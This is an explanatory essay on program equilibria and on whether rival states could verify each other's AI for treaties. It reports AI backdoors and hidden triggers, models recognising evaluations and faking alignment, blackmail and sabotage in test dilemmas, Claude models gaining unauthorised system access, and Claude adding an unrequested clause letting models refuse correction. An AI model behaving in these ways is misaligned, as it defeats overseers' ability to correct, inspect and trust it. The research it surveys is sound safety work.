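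In Oesterheld's solution, a program cooperates outright with some small probability *e*, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the simulation does. When two copies of this program meet, each level of simulation has a chance *e* of being the last, so the chain eventually ends, after 1/*e* levels on average. The last level cooperates and every level above copies it, so both programs always cooperate.

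Against this program, a constant defector gets 5 with probability *e* and 1 the rest of the time, or 1 + 4*e* on average. If *e* is below 0.5, this is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. If *e* is 0.01, the defector averages 1.04.

Deterring an opponent that defects only occasionally requires a smaller *e*. Suppose *e* is 0.4 and the opponent cooperates at random 80% of the time. Oesterheld's program then cooperates 88% of the time, and the opponent averages about 3.02, slightly more than it would get by always cooperating. With these payoffs, *e* has to be at most one third to ensure that no opponent gains by randomly defecting some of the time. But a smaller *e* means a longer chain of simulations, and the forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* names long run times as one of the program's weaknesses.

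Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The simulation takes the place of the previous round. He shows that designers can use the same method to turn other strategies for repeated games into programs for a single round.

This approach is less brittle than matching texts. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that simulation-based programs respond in the same way to any two opponents that behave alike, and that they are more practical than programs that search for proofs. But Oesterheld's program does not work in general with three or more players. If each of three programs simulates both of the others, every simulation can start two more, and when *e* is below one half the process may never end.

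### Many possible deals, including unfair ones

Programs that read each other can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that, in any game, they can sustain every outcome the players can produce through their own choices, which may be random, as long as each player gets at least its threat point, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it. As before, the programs compare texts. If one player's program differs from the agreed one, all the others hold that player down to its threat point.

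Economists call results like this folk theorems. The older ones are about repeated games, where players can punish each other in later rounds. Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved one for conditional commitments in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). In their model, two players choose commitment devices that respond to each other. Such devices can support every feasible outcome in which both players get at least what they could secure for themselves. Critch and colleagues note that the four researchers had human institutions in mind, such as firms that compete on price or sign contracts.

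In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat point is 1, because a player who defects never gets less than that. Many outcomes give both players more than 1, and some are very unfair. Suppose the agreed program has A defect 60% of the time while B always cooperates. A gets 4.2 on average and B gets 1.2. B would much prefer 3 each, but if it submits any other program, A's program will defect and B will get at most 1. This is therefore a program equilibrium too, as is the same arrangement with the roles reversed.

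Conditional commitments therefore make many deals enforceable, but they don't determine which one the parties will choose. The two players dividing $100 could use such commitments to enforce any split in the bargaining range, but they would still have to agree on one. If their programs required different splits, they would reach no deal. DUPOC seems to avoid this problem because it is built to look for mutual cooperation, which is the obvious fair outcome in a symmetrical dilemma. Disputes over territory or the size of two arsenals rarely have an obvious fair outcome.

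The possible deals also depend on how the programs work. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows that programs that simulate each other can support the full range of outcomes if they share a source of random numbers, but not if each generates its own.

### How much transparency is enough

All of these results assume that each side can read the other's program completely. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) examines what happens when they can't. The paper is mainly about preventing collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other, but the same mathematics applies to rivals who want to cooperate.

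They first wrote the theory of proof-based programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. The proofs settle 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on whether a program can prove, within its own length limit, that another program's search of the same length will fail, which is an open question in logic.

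When DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, so CUPOD gets 0. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC gives you CUPOD, and the same swap turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. The two programs must therefore do opposite things. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

Duclaux and colleagues correct a mistake by Critch and colleagues about a program that defects if it can prove the statement "if this program cooperates, the other will defect". In an exercise they marked as easy, Critch and colleagues gave the answer that this program and an unconditional cooperator would both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, given a large enough limit on proof length, the program defects against everyone. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. A proof of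 the statement would make the program defect, which would make the first half false and the whole statement true. By Löb's theorem, the program can therefore prove the statement, whatever its opponent does.

The error went uncorrected for four years in a paper by specialists, even though the program was only a few lines long. A government that adopted the program relying on its description would have committed itself to defect. People can misunderstand code they are able to read, so machine-checked proofs look close to essential for commitments of this kind.

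Duclaux and colleagues then ran experiments on eight of the programs: DUPOC, CUPOD, a constant cooperator, a constant defector and four programs that test how their opponent treats simpler programs. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. With full transparency, this game has equilibria in which both sides always cooperate, others in which both always defect, and one in which both cooperate about 61% of the time.

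To see which of these would emerge, they simulated 1,000 populations with random starting mixtures of programs. Programs that earned more than average became more common. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one. When they added two programs that each defect against one particular opponent, one of them targeting DUPOC, 97.5% of populations still reached full cooperation, and 95.9% did under the opposite assumption about the open question in logic.

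Under partial transparency, each program receives probabilities for which of the eight programs it is facing. The level of transparency is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes on average, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). The level would be one third if the information always narrowed the eight candidates to four, and two thirds if it always narrowed them to two.

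Each program also has a caution level, the minimum probability it must place on facing an opponent it would cooperate with before it cooperates. In the experiments, programs had trouble telling apart either opponents that behave alike or opponents whose code looks alike, depending on the type of information they received. The table gives the lowest level of transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

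| Confidence required before cooperating | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With a required confidence of 80%, information about behaviour and a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium results in mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges, where they kept cycling and cooperated about a fifth of the time.

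Judging by these numbers, cooperation can survive considerable uncertainty about the other side. But a state that could be destroyed by misplaced trust belongs near the bottom of the table. The thresholds also depend on the payoffs and on the choice of eight programs. Under the opposite assumption about the open question in logic, each caution level no longer has a single threshold, although high transparency still produces full cooperation.

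A more serious limitation of these experiments is that the eight programs are fixed, and none of them imitates a cooperator in order to cheat. A theorem in the same paper covers such deception. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. So even a lot of information about a rival's program can be worthless if it leaves out the part the rival could change.

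### From short programs to neural networks and governments

DUPOC is a few lines of code, each written for a purpose. A modern AI system is a neural network, whose behaviour comes from an enormous set of numbers, called weights, that nobody wrote by hand. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that feeding one network's weights into another would take far too much computation to be practical. It is also unclear what the second network would learn from them, since weights have no readable structure and many different sets can produce the same behaviour.

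They also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine how every possible program will behave. This is a limited problem for DUPOC, which only has to analyse programs whose designers want them to be analysed and defects against the rest. A party that wanted cooperation would have a reason to make its program easy to analyse, but nobody knows how to make a powerful neural network easy to analyse in this sense.

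The network can get around this by writing a short program and letting that program make the decision, as language models do in the experiments in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025). The other side then has to understand only the program. This should work when the decision is simple enough to write down in advance, such as releasing a payment when a sensor reports a delivery. It is much harder to write a short program that decides whether a rival's new factory breaks an arms treaty. If the program has to consult the network to decide, the other side still has to understand the network.

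A program may not need to be certain that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues analyse a version of DUPOC that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with at least some probability *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q* itself. If the limit on proof length is large enough and *q* is at least one half, two copies both cooperate with a probability of at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90% if *q* is 95%. They expect similar results for any system that can derive beliefs from other beliefs and reason about how it does so. But this version still needs a valid proof about the probability, and no one can yet produce one for how a large neural network would behave in a crisis.

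Simulation looks more promising, because anyone with a copy of a network can run it without understanding it. In Oesterheld's game, the opponent's program receives the same input in the simulation as in the real encounter, so it cannot distinguish the two. But a real AI system takes in messages, dates and news, any of which could serve as the kind of hidden trigger described earlier.

Each side must also know that the code it read is the code that will run. In the theory, the players submit their programs and cannot change them afterwards. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, list changes to the code after inspection as one obstacle to program equilibrium. They describe a partial remedy, the trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can give outsiders cryptographic evidence of which code is running inside it. Researchers have broken into such environments,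 for example by measuring the timing of a chip's memory. A state would also have to trust whoever made the chip.

Critch and colleagues think that governments and companies could cooperate in the same way as two copies of DUPOC. Each institution would first adopt rules and a culture that lead it to cooperate once it is convinced that the other will. Representatives would then inspect each other's policies and personnel, and both sides would sign a document predicting that they will cooperate. The document would give each side the evidence that its own rules require, so it would work without being a contract or containing penalties.

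An institution's rules are a much weaker constraint than a program's code, because officials can reinterpret or ignore them and the next government can repeal them. Inspection on this scale would also face Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security.

A government can overrule even a perfectly readable program. Tennenholtz notes that the computer that runs the players' programs may not be the authority that carries out their choices.

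## Whether one side can know what the other's AI will do

Nobody can prove how a large neural network will behave, as they can for a program of a few lines, so a government that wanted its AI to serve as a commitment would have to convince its rival in some other way. It could let the rival test an exact copy of the AI, read the network's internal workings, or inspect and repeat its training. It could also let a weaker AI that the rival trusts cross-examine the stronger one.

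The rival worries that the builder may be honestly mistaken about what its own AI will do, or that the builder may be cheating. The obvious way to cheat is a backdoor, the kind of hidden trigger described earlier.

How much an inspection should reassure B depends on how often a backdoored AI would pass it. Suppose B thinks A's AI is equally likely to be genuine or backdoored, and that a genuine AI always passes. If nine in ten backdoored AIs would also pass, a pass raises B's confidence that the AI is genuine only from 50% to 53%. If one in ten would pass, it rises to 91%. A state that risked being conquered would want something like 99% confidence, which requires an inspection that catches about 99 of every 100 backdoored AIs.

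### Testing a copy

Rob Wiblin argued for copy testing when speaking to Dafoe on 80,000 Hours. He said an AI that settled disputes could build up a record of fair rulings, and exactly the same model would hear the next case. Because people change, he argued, the AI's record would be better evidence of how it will rule than a human judge's.

If a copy passes 1,000 tests drawn at random from the situations it will face, B can be 95% confident that it would fail in less than about 0.3% of those situations. That assurance is enough for many commercial purposes.

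The calculation doesn't hold if the builder has chosen which inputs cause failures. Suppose the trigger is a string of 20 letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, and a tester who tried a billion every second would need about 600 billion years to try them all. Random tests would almost never hit the right one, so nearly every backdoored AI would pass, and B would be almost as unsure as before the tests.

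An AI might also pass evaluations without any backdoor. Current systems already recognize when someone is evaluating them, according to *Returning to ARC*, and an AI that wanted to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation. Better disguised tests would help, but it is hard to fake a war or a coup for a system that can check the news.

B also needs the copy. If A keeps it on its own computers and only lets B send in questions, B can't be sure which AI is answering.

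### Reading the network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. OpenAI researchers, for example, took a model that sometimes gave misaligned answers and collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts. They looked for the internal features that contributed most to the difference. Many of the top features were related to misconduct, with associated words such as "fraudulent", "hacker" and "immoral".

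This is real progress, but the researchers started with examples of the bad behaviour. An inspector looking for a backdoor has no such examples, because the AI behaves well until it meets the trigger. Dafoe adds that a builder could hide a backdoor too subtle for the inspector to notice, and that this backdoor could reverse the meaning of everything else the inspector had read.

Carl Shulman told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that checking another side's AI is like checking commercial software. Russian or Chinese security agencies can search Windows for deliberate weaknesses, and if they find one they can stop trusting American software. They cannot find every weakness, so a search that turns up nothing is weak evidence that the software is safe. An AI has more places to hide a backdoor, because there can be one in the neural network as well as in the ordinary software that runs it.

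Two of the leading interpretability teams have since moved away from trying to understand networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break networks into parts it could understand and explain how they interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour as it happens and finding its causes afterwards. These are sensible priorities for a developer studying its own models, but a suspicious rival would need something much closer to complete understanding.

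Lindsey also explains why an easier method, reading the reasoning an AI writes out, is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An inspector who relied on written reasoning would miss more of the AI's thinking with each generation.

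States may have legitimate reasons to put backdoors in their own AIs. Wiblin suggested that the United States could build its national security models to malfunction if another country ran them, which would make them hardly worth stealing. Dafoe thought the mere possibility of such a backdoor could deter theft. That possibility would also give thieves a reason to get better at detecting backdoors, and owners a reason to get better at hiding them. Inspectors who found a backdoor could not tell from its existence alone whether it was meant to stop thieves or to break a treaty.

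### Inspecting the training and repeating it

Wiblin asked Shulman whether two rivals could avoid these problems by examining how the AI was made. Both would inspect all the training data, and each would then train the model from scratch to confirm that this produced the same weights. Programmers do something similar when they compile published source code and compare the result with the program they were given. Matching weights would show that the disclosed data and methods had produced the AI and that nobody had altered it afterwards.

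It wouldn't show that the data were harmless. Shulman thought Wiblin was too optimistic, because people have deliberately slipped vulnerabilities into open-source software, where anyone can read the code. Training data seem to have the same weakness. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), an AI produced data that looked harmless to a monitor but taught a small model to misbehave.

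The inspection would also have to cover every stage of training, because an inspector who checked only the final stage could judge two models to be the same when their values differ. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training at the end could still have different values, because they had earlier been trained on documents about different codes of conduct.

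Shulman still thought that complete records would help. A cheat would have to keep the data, the code and the minutes of every meeting consistent, and each extra record is another chance to make a mistake. But a rival that can use the records to repeat the training also gets the AI itself. Wiblin conceded that in many of the most important cases the two sides would be unwilling to hand over the data.

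### Questions from a weaker AI

Shulman suggested that a side that has fallen behind could have its weaker AI cross-examine the stronger one. This could work because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, it is hard to find the prime factors of a very large number, but easy to check them by multiplying them together. The weaker AI could insist on evidence it could check and look for contradictions in the stronger AI's answers. Shulman had in mind rules like those that keep scientists honest, such as announcing a hypothesis before an experiment and filming the experiment.

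Researchers can test such rules by rewarding a strong AI for getting lies past a weaker judge. Shulman described an early experiment of this kind by the research group Redwood Research, which had GPT-4 write programs containing backdoors and tested procedures for getting correct code without letting the backdoors through. The procedures helped but did not stop every backdoor.

The main advantage of cross-examination is that A doesn't have to hand over its weights. But it works best for claims that come with evidence. A claimed factorisation can be checked by multiplying the factors, but there is no similar check for the claim "this AI will honour the treaty in a crisis". The AI itself may not know whether it will. If its builder gave it a backdoor that it doesn't know about, it could answer every question honestly and still be wrong about itself.

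Some evidence suggests that AIs' reports about themselves are unreliable in a more ordinary way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's values. The models then gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think, and the gap was still there in Claude Opus 4.5.

B could use all four methods together. If each independently missed 30% of backdoors, fewer than 1% would get past all four. But a competent cheat would look for one backdoor that beat every method, so the misses would be related.

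### When nobody is cheating

Even if the builder is honest, B would want to know whether the AI's good behaviour in training carries over to a crisis, which will be unlike anything in the training data.

Kutasov and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on this. In fictional dilemmas where an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also gave good ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of examples.

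They got the same improvement from a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, made up of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. These conversations look much less like the test. The model trained on them also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour, which suggests that it had learned something more general than how to pass the test.

Results for released models are more worrying for anyone who relies on tests. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero without this training. Yet in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. A rival who had seen only the blackmail scores would have thought the two about equally trustworthy. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test makes misalignment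 harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. A government could make this mistake in good faith by preparing its AI for an inspection it knew was coming.

Some fixes also work outside the conditions in which they were developed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train out ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best fixes still worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in long conversations with an auditor, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults, and a treaty partner worries most about faults that nobody has thought to look for.

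By December 2026 Lindsey thought that alignment training often carries over poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some kinds of training carry over much further than others. They had to run the experiments to find out which, and they say their audits cannot rule out catastrophic behaviour in situations they did not test.

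Incidents in the summer of 2026 show how hard it is even for a developer to predict what its AI will do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, and a similar case in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic had deliberately switched off some safeguards for these evaluations, and it blamed poor operational security as well as the models. But it also identified two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which it had described in earlier reports. The incidents happened even though Anthropic had full access to the models and knew about these tendencies, and a foreign inspector would start with less access and knowledge.

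### An AI that both sides build

Dafoe credits Shulman with a proposal that avoids some of these obstacles, in which the rivals' AIs jointly build a third AI to make decisions for both sides. The two AIs would build it from scratch, so each could check it for backdoors.

With a third AI, neither side has to open up its own, which can remain as secretive and partisan as its government likes. Cheating should also be harder than with a finished AI, because a saboteur would have to act while the other side's AI was watching. Both sides would have the full training records from the start, and each could repeat the training without taking anything that belonged to the other. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that this could solve many problems, provided the two sides could verify that the third AI was fair.

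Shulman's own remarks in 2024 suggest that this condition would be hard to meet. He thought it was then very difficult to be sure that an AI from another company or country had the loyalties its makers claimed, and especially that it would not switch loyalties when given a code. He did not think a full history of how the AI was made would settle the matter. Joint construction supplies such a history, so it reduces the problem but does not remove it.

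Joint construction also only partly solves the problem Shulman saw, that a side with a lead is reluctant to hand over the weights that give it leverage. If the third AI is as capable as the leader's own, the leader has to share much of what it knows about building one. If it is less capable, the leader keeps a stronger AI than the one meant to govern both sides. In both cases, the weaker side depends on its weaker AI to notice anything the leader's AI slips into the design.

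The builders might bias the design without any instruction from their governments. *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, gives a small example, though it is only one person's anecdote. Lundqvist asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write training documents that would make a model more willing to accept correction, even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested clause allowing a model to decline to carry out a change it finds abhorrent. The experiment failed, and when Lundqvist questioned Claude, it admitted adding the clause.

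Shulman mentioned ways to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. Developers could train the AI further, so that a trigger could no longer control what it does, or have several AIs vote. Suppose the rivals used three jointly built AIs and acted only on a majority. If each had a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance that two or more were flawed would be 2.8%. Keeping the flaws unrelated would require separate teams, data and methods, since a trigger that worked on all three would make the vote worthless.

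The rivals would also have to decide who could change the third AI later. Shulman pointed out, in discussing automated armies, that AIs that refuse to take part in a coup are no use if the plotters can reprogram them. A jointly built AI would similarly have to resist tampering by either government, or it would bind neither. But that resistance would also make it harder to correct a flaw that both sides missed. The rivals could require both governments to agree to any change, but the side that benefited from a flaw could then refuse to fix it.

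### The Pentagon and its supplier

The scheme also assumes that each government can trust its own AI. Shulman warned that a contractor might be able to use a code word to make the US military's AI systems work for the contractor instead. He thought this risk gave governments a strong reason to fund research on detecting such backdoors, whether or not they planned to sign a treaty.

In 2026 the US government had a dispute with Anthropic over a much more open kind of influence, a contract that prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. When the company refused to relax these terms, the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, excluded Claude from its supply chain. On September 25 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

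The law lets agencies exclude a product if someone might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. The majority pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way had also left the Department unsure whether Claude would do what it needed. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's conclusion that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design".

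The ruling may not last. In a separate case about a different rule, a federal judge in California had found that summer that the Pentagon acted illegally when it punished Anthropic for its criticism. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the appeals court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision, and that Congress's words show it had other threats in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

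However the case ends, it shows how a government may react to an AI it does not fully control. The Department could not predict whether Claude would perform, even though Anthropic is an American company and had put its prohibitions in a contract. A rival government would have far less information for making such a prediction.

An AI can hold a state to a commitment only if it has restrictions that the state cannot remove at will, and the Department treated roughly this kind of restriction as a national security risk. It might view limits differently if it had chosen them itself in return for equal limits on a rival, which Anthropic did not offer. But it would then have to rely on an AI that a hostile state had helped to design.

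## Negotiation and inspection through an AI that keeps secrets

Few governments would hand their decisions to an AI that a rival had helped to build. Researchers have also proposed a much smaller role, in which an AI would examine both sides' secrets and give one short answer, such as the terms of a deal. The parties would then erase everything it had seen. This could reduce the danger from private information, which would still be a cause of war even if rivals could make perfectly reliable promises.

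In one version, which Dafoe described to 80,000 Hours, each side puts an AI delegate in a box, and the delegates bargain there. Only a proposed deal or a message that there is no deal can leave the box. Human negotiators hold back because whatever they reveal may help the other side later, so they bargain slowly and make sacrifices to show that they could walk away. Delegates in a box could be frank, since the other government would never learn what they said.

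In another version, a neutral AI mediator hears both sides and proposes a deal. For arms inspection, the AI would be an auditor that outputs only "compliant" or "not compliant".

Schlegel and Sun imagine two countries that each send a general to inspect the other's bases and weapons. The generals agree on a settlement that reflects how a war would have gone, then forget what they saw, so neither country can use it to plan an attack. Unlike a human go-between, an AI could actually erase its memory, provided that each country could be sure no copy survived.

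Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, model a negotiation between an inventor and an investor. The inventor has to explain the idea to get paid, but an investor who has heard it can use it without paying. Suppose the invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. If the two negotiate directly, the inventor keeps quiet and gets 40. If AI agents negotiate for them in an environment that deletes everything unless they reach a deal, the inventor's agent can safely explain the whole idea. In the model, the agents then split the extra 60 evenly, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor gets 30.

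In the business version, the same program can release the invention and the payment together. States would lack this advantage, because a program can't hand over a province. The box could find a deal between states, but something else would have to make both sides keep it.

### An example with a hidden cost of war

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and each has an even chance of winning a war. War would do 0.1 of damage to A, so fighting is worth 0.4 to A. It would do either 0.05 or 0.35 of damage to B, with equal probability, and only B knows which. Fighting is therefore worth 0.45 to a tough B and 0.15 to a weak one. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

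| | If B is tough | If B is weak | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A offers 0.45 | Peace, A gets 0.55 | Peace, A gets 0.55 | 0.55 |
| A offers 0.15 | War, A gets 0.40 | Peace, A gets 0.85 | 0.625 |
| A knows B's cost and offers just enough | Peace, A gets 0.55 | Peace, A gets 0.85 | 0.70 |

A does better on average by offering 0.15, so it risks war, which breaks out in the half of cases where B is tough. Each war destroys 0.15, the combined losses of A and a tough B from fighting, so the average loss is 0.075.

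Now suppose B can prove its cost of war inside the box, and the box outputs 0.45 for a tough B and 0.15 for a weak one. Both accept, so there is no war, and the two sides together save 0.075 on average.

In this version A gets the whole saving, and B has no reason to take part. The parties could fix this by programming the box to share the saving. If a tough B got 0.525 instead of 0.45, A would still average 0.6625, more than it gets by gambling. A weak B would gain nothing by taking part, but it couldn't hide by staying away, because A would then guess that it was weak.

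If B can only claim to be tough, nothing improves, because a weak B would make the same claim and A would go back to offering 0.15.

An imperfect proof can still prevent war. Suppose a tough B always passes the check and a weak B that pretends to be tough sometimes gets caught. If the check catches more than half of the pretenders, a B that passes is more than two-thirds likely to be tough. A then does better by offering it 0.45 than by gambling, so there is no war. This is a much lower standard than the 99% a state might demand when looking for backdoors in a rival's AI, but the threshold depends on the numbers in the example. If a weak B had more to lose from war, A would have more to gain by gambling, and the check would have to catch more pretenders.

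### What a mediator can do without evidence

A mediator might try to get the truth out of B without proof by making it risky to lie. For example, it could break off half of the negotiations in which B claimed to be tough, which would lead to war. A weak B that lied would then get 0.15 from war half the time and 0.45 from a deal the other half, or 0.30 on average, so the mediator would have to offer it 0.30 to admit that it was weak. A would then average about 0.59, less than the 0.625 it gets by gambling, so it would refuse to take part.

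Economists have known since 1983 that this difficulty is general. That year, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite published a theorem that DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, cite as a famous example of how rational bargaining can fail. It concerns a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them. Without an outside subsidy, no mediator can ensure that every worthwhile sale takes place if the ranges of possible values overlap and both parties are free to walk away.

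To see why, suppose one state owns an island it values at 40, and another state values the island at 60. Each has a reason to misstate how much it values the island to get a better price. The mediator could remove that reason by charging the buyer the seller's stated value and paying the seller the buyer's stated value. Each side's claim would then affect whether the sale happened but not the price it got, so neither could gain by lying. But the mediator would collect 40 and pay out 60, losing 20. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no cleverer scheme could eliminate the need for a subsidy.

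How much this matters depends on the stakes. Suppose a buyer and a seller each value an item at anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The best an unsubsidised mediator can do is complete the sale only when the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's. About 44% of worthwhile sales would fall through, but these would be the ones with the least to gain, so the mediator would still secure 84% of the possible gains. That is tolerable for trade, but much less so when a failed deal means a war, which destroys a lot even if the two sides were close to agreement.

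A more intelligent mediator can't get around the theorem, since it applies to every possible set of rules. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, published in 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, accepts this and suggests designing AI mediators so that lying to them is rarely worthwhile, or so that the parties find it hard to tell when it would be. The more promising use of AI is to check the parties' claims, so that the theorem's assumptions no longer hold. An AI that forgets what it has seen could examine war plans and stockpile records that no government would show to a foreign official.

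A sealed negotiation looks more useful for correcting mistakes about military strength than mistakes about resolve, because strength is easier to document. Records can show how many shells an army has, but a government's willingness to fight exists mostly in its leaders' minds. Leaders who expected an AI to read the minutes of their meetings could pretend in every meeting to be more willing to fight than they were.

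### Revealing a secret only to a party that is bound

A tough B with good evidence may not need a box, because it could publish the evidence. A would then assume that any B that kept silent was weak. Game theorists call this unraveling, and under some conditions the possibility of proof is enough to get all the private information revealed.

DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example in which it fails. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more from attacking the wrong one, so it won't attack without knowing which is right. Inspectors let in to see how strong country 2's army is would also find the weak point, so a strong country 2 keeps them out. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer, and they go to war. In 1904,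 Japan similarly couldn't prove its strength without giving away its plan of attack.

Their solution extends the theory of programs that read each other. Each side chooses a device that decides what to reveal and what to do afterwards, and both decisions can depend on the other side's device. In the example, country 1's device would be bound to accept a fair division of the territory and to leave the weak point alone. Country 2's device would open its records to a device bound in this way. If country 1 chose any other device, country 2's would reveal nothing and treat country 1 as harshly as it could.

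DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any outcome the players can produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself if the others hid their private information from it and tried to minimize its payoff. These outcomes include efficient ones, in which no player could do better without another doing worse. Earlier work on commitment devices didn't achieve this because its devices couldn't verify private information.

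The theorem is less surprising given its main assumption, that a device can withhold private information but can't falsify it. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite found by assuming that the parties can check each other's claims, which is the hardest part in practice. As with other conditional commitments, the theorem doesn't determine which of the many efficient deals the parties will choose.

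They also wrote a program that does the job of these devices, based on Oesterheld's method of simulating the opponent and occasionally cooperating without checking. A cheat can exploit the unchecked cooperation, but if it happens 1% of the time, the cheat can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

A program that reads the other side's program might find secrets in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both AIs in a secure box, where they can read each other completely but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only what each side's device has agreed to reveal. If either tries to send out more, the box deletes its contents. The scheme needs no mediator because the copies make all the decisions and the box only provides security. But both sides would need to be far more transparent and far better able to bind themselves than any institution or AI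 system was in 2023, and DiGiovanni and Clifton present the scheme as an ideal to work towards.

### Inspecting weapons without learning how to attack them

Forethought applies the idea to monitoring. Two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor goes through all of the first organisation's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then sends both organisations a report on its conclusions, how good its access was, and whether anyone tried to mislead it. The auditor's servers delete the data. In more ambitious versions, robot inspectors might visit offices and interview staff.

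In arms control, an inspected state could give a perfectly sealed AI auditor complete access, and its rival would still learn only whether the state was complying. That would ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. The sensor that checked missiles under the 1987 treaty worked this way on a small scale. An AI could extend the method to questions that require judgement, such as whether a laboratory's purchases, staff and experiments amount to a weapons programme.

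Even short answers can leak a lot if there are enough of them. Each yes-or-no question can halve the number of places where something might be, so 20 questions are enough to pick out one site among a million. An inspector who could keep asking whether a given area contained missiles would soon have a list of targets. A treaty would therefore have to fix in advance which questions inspectors could ask and how many.

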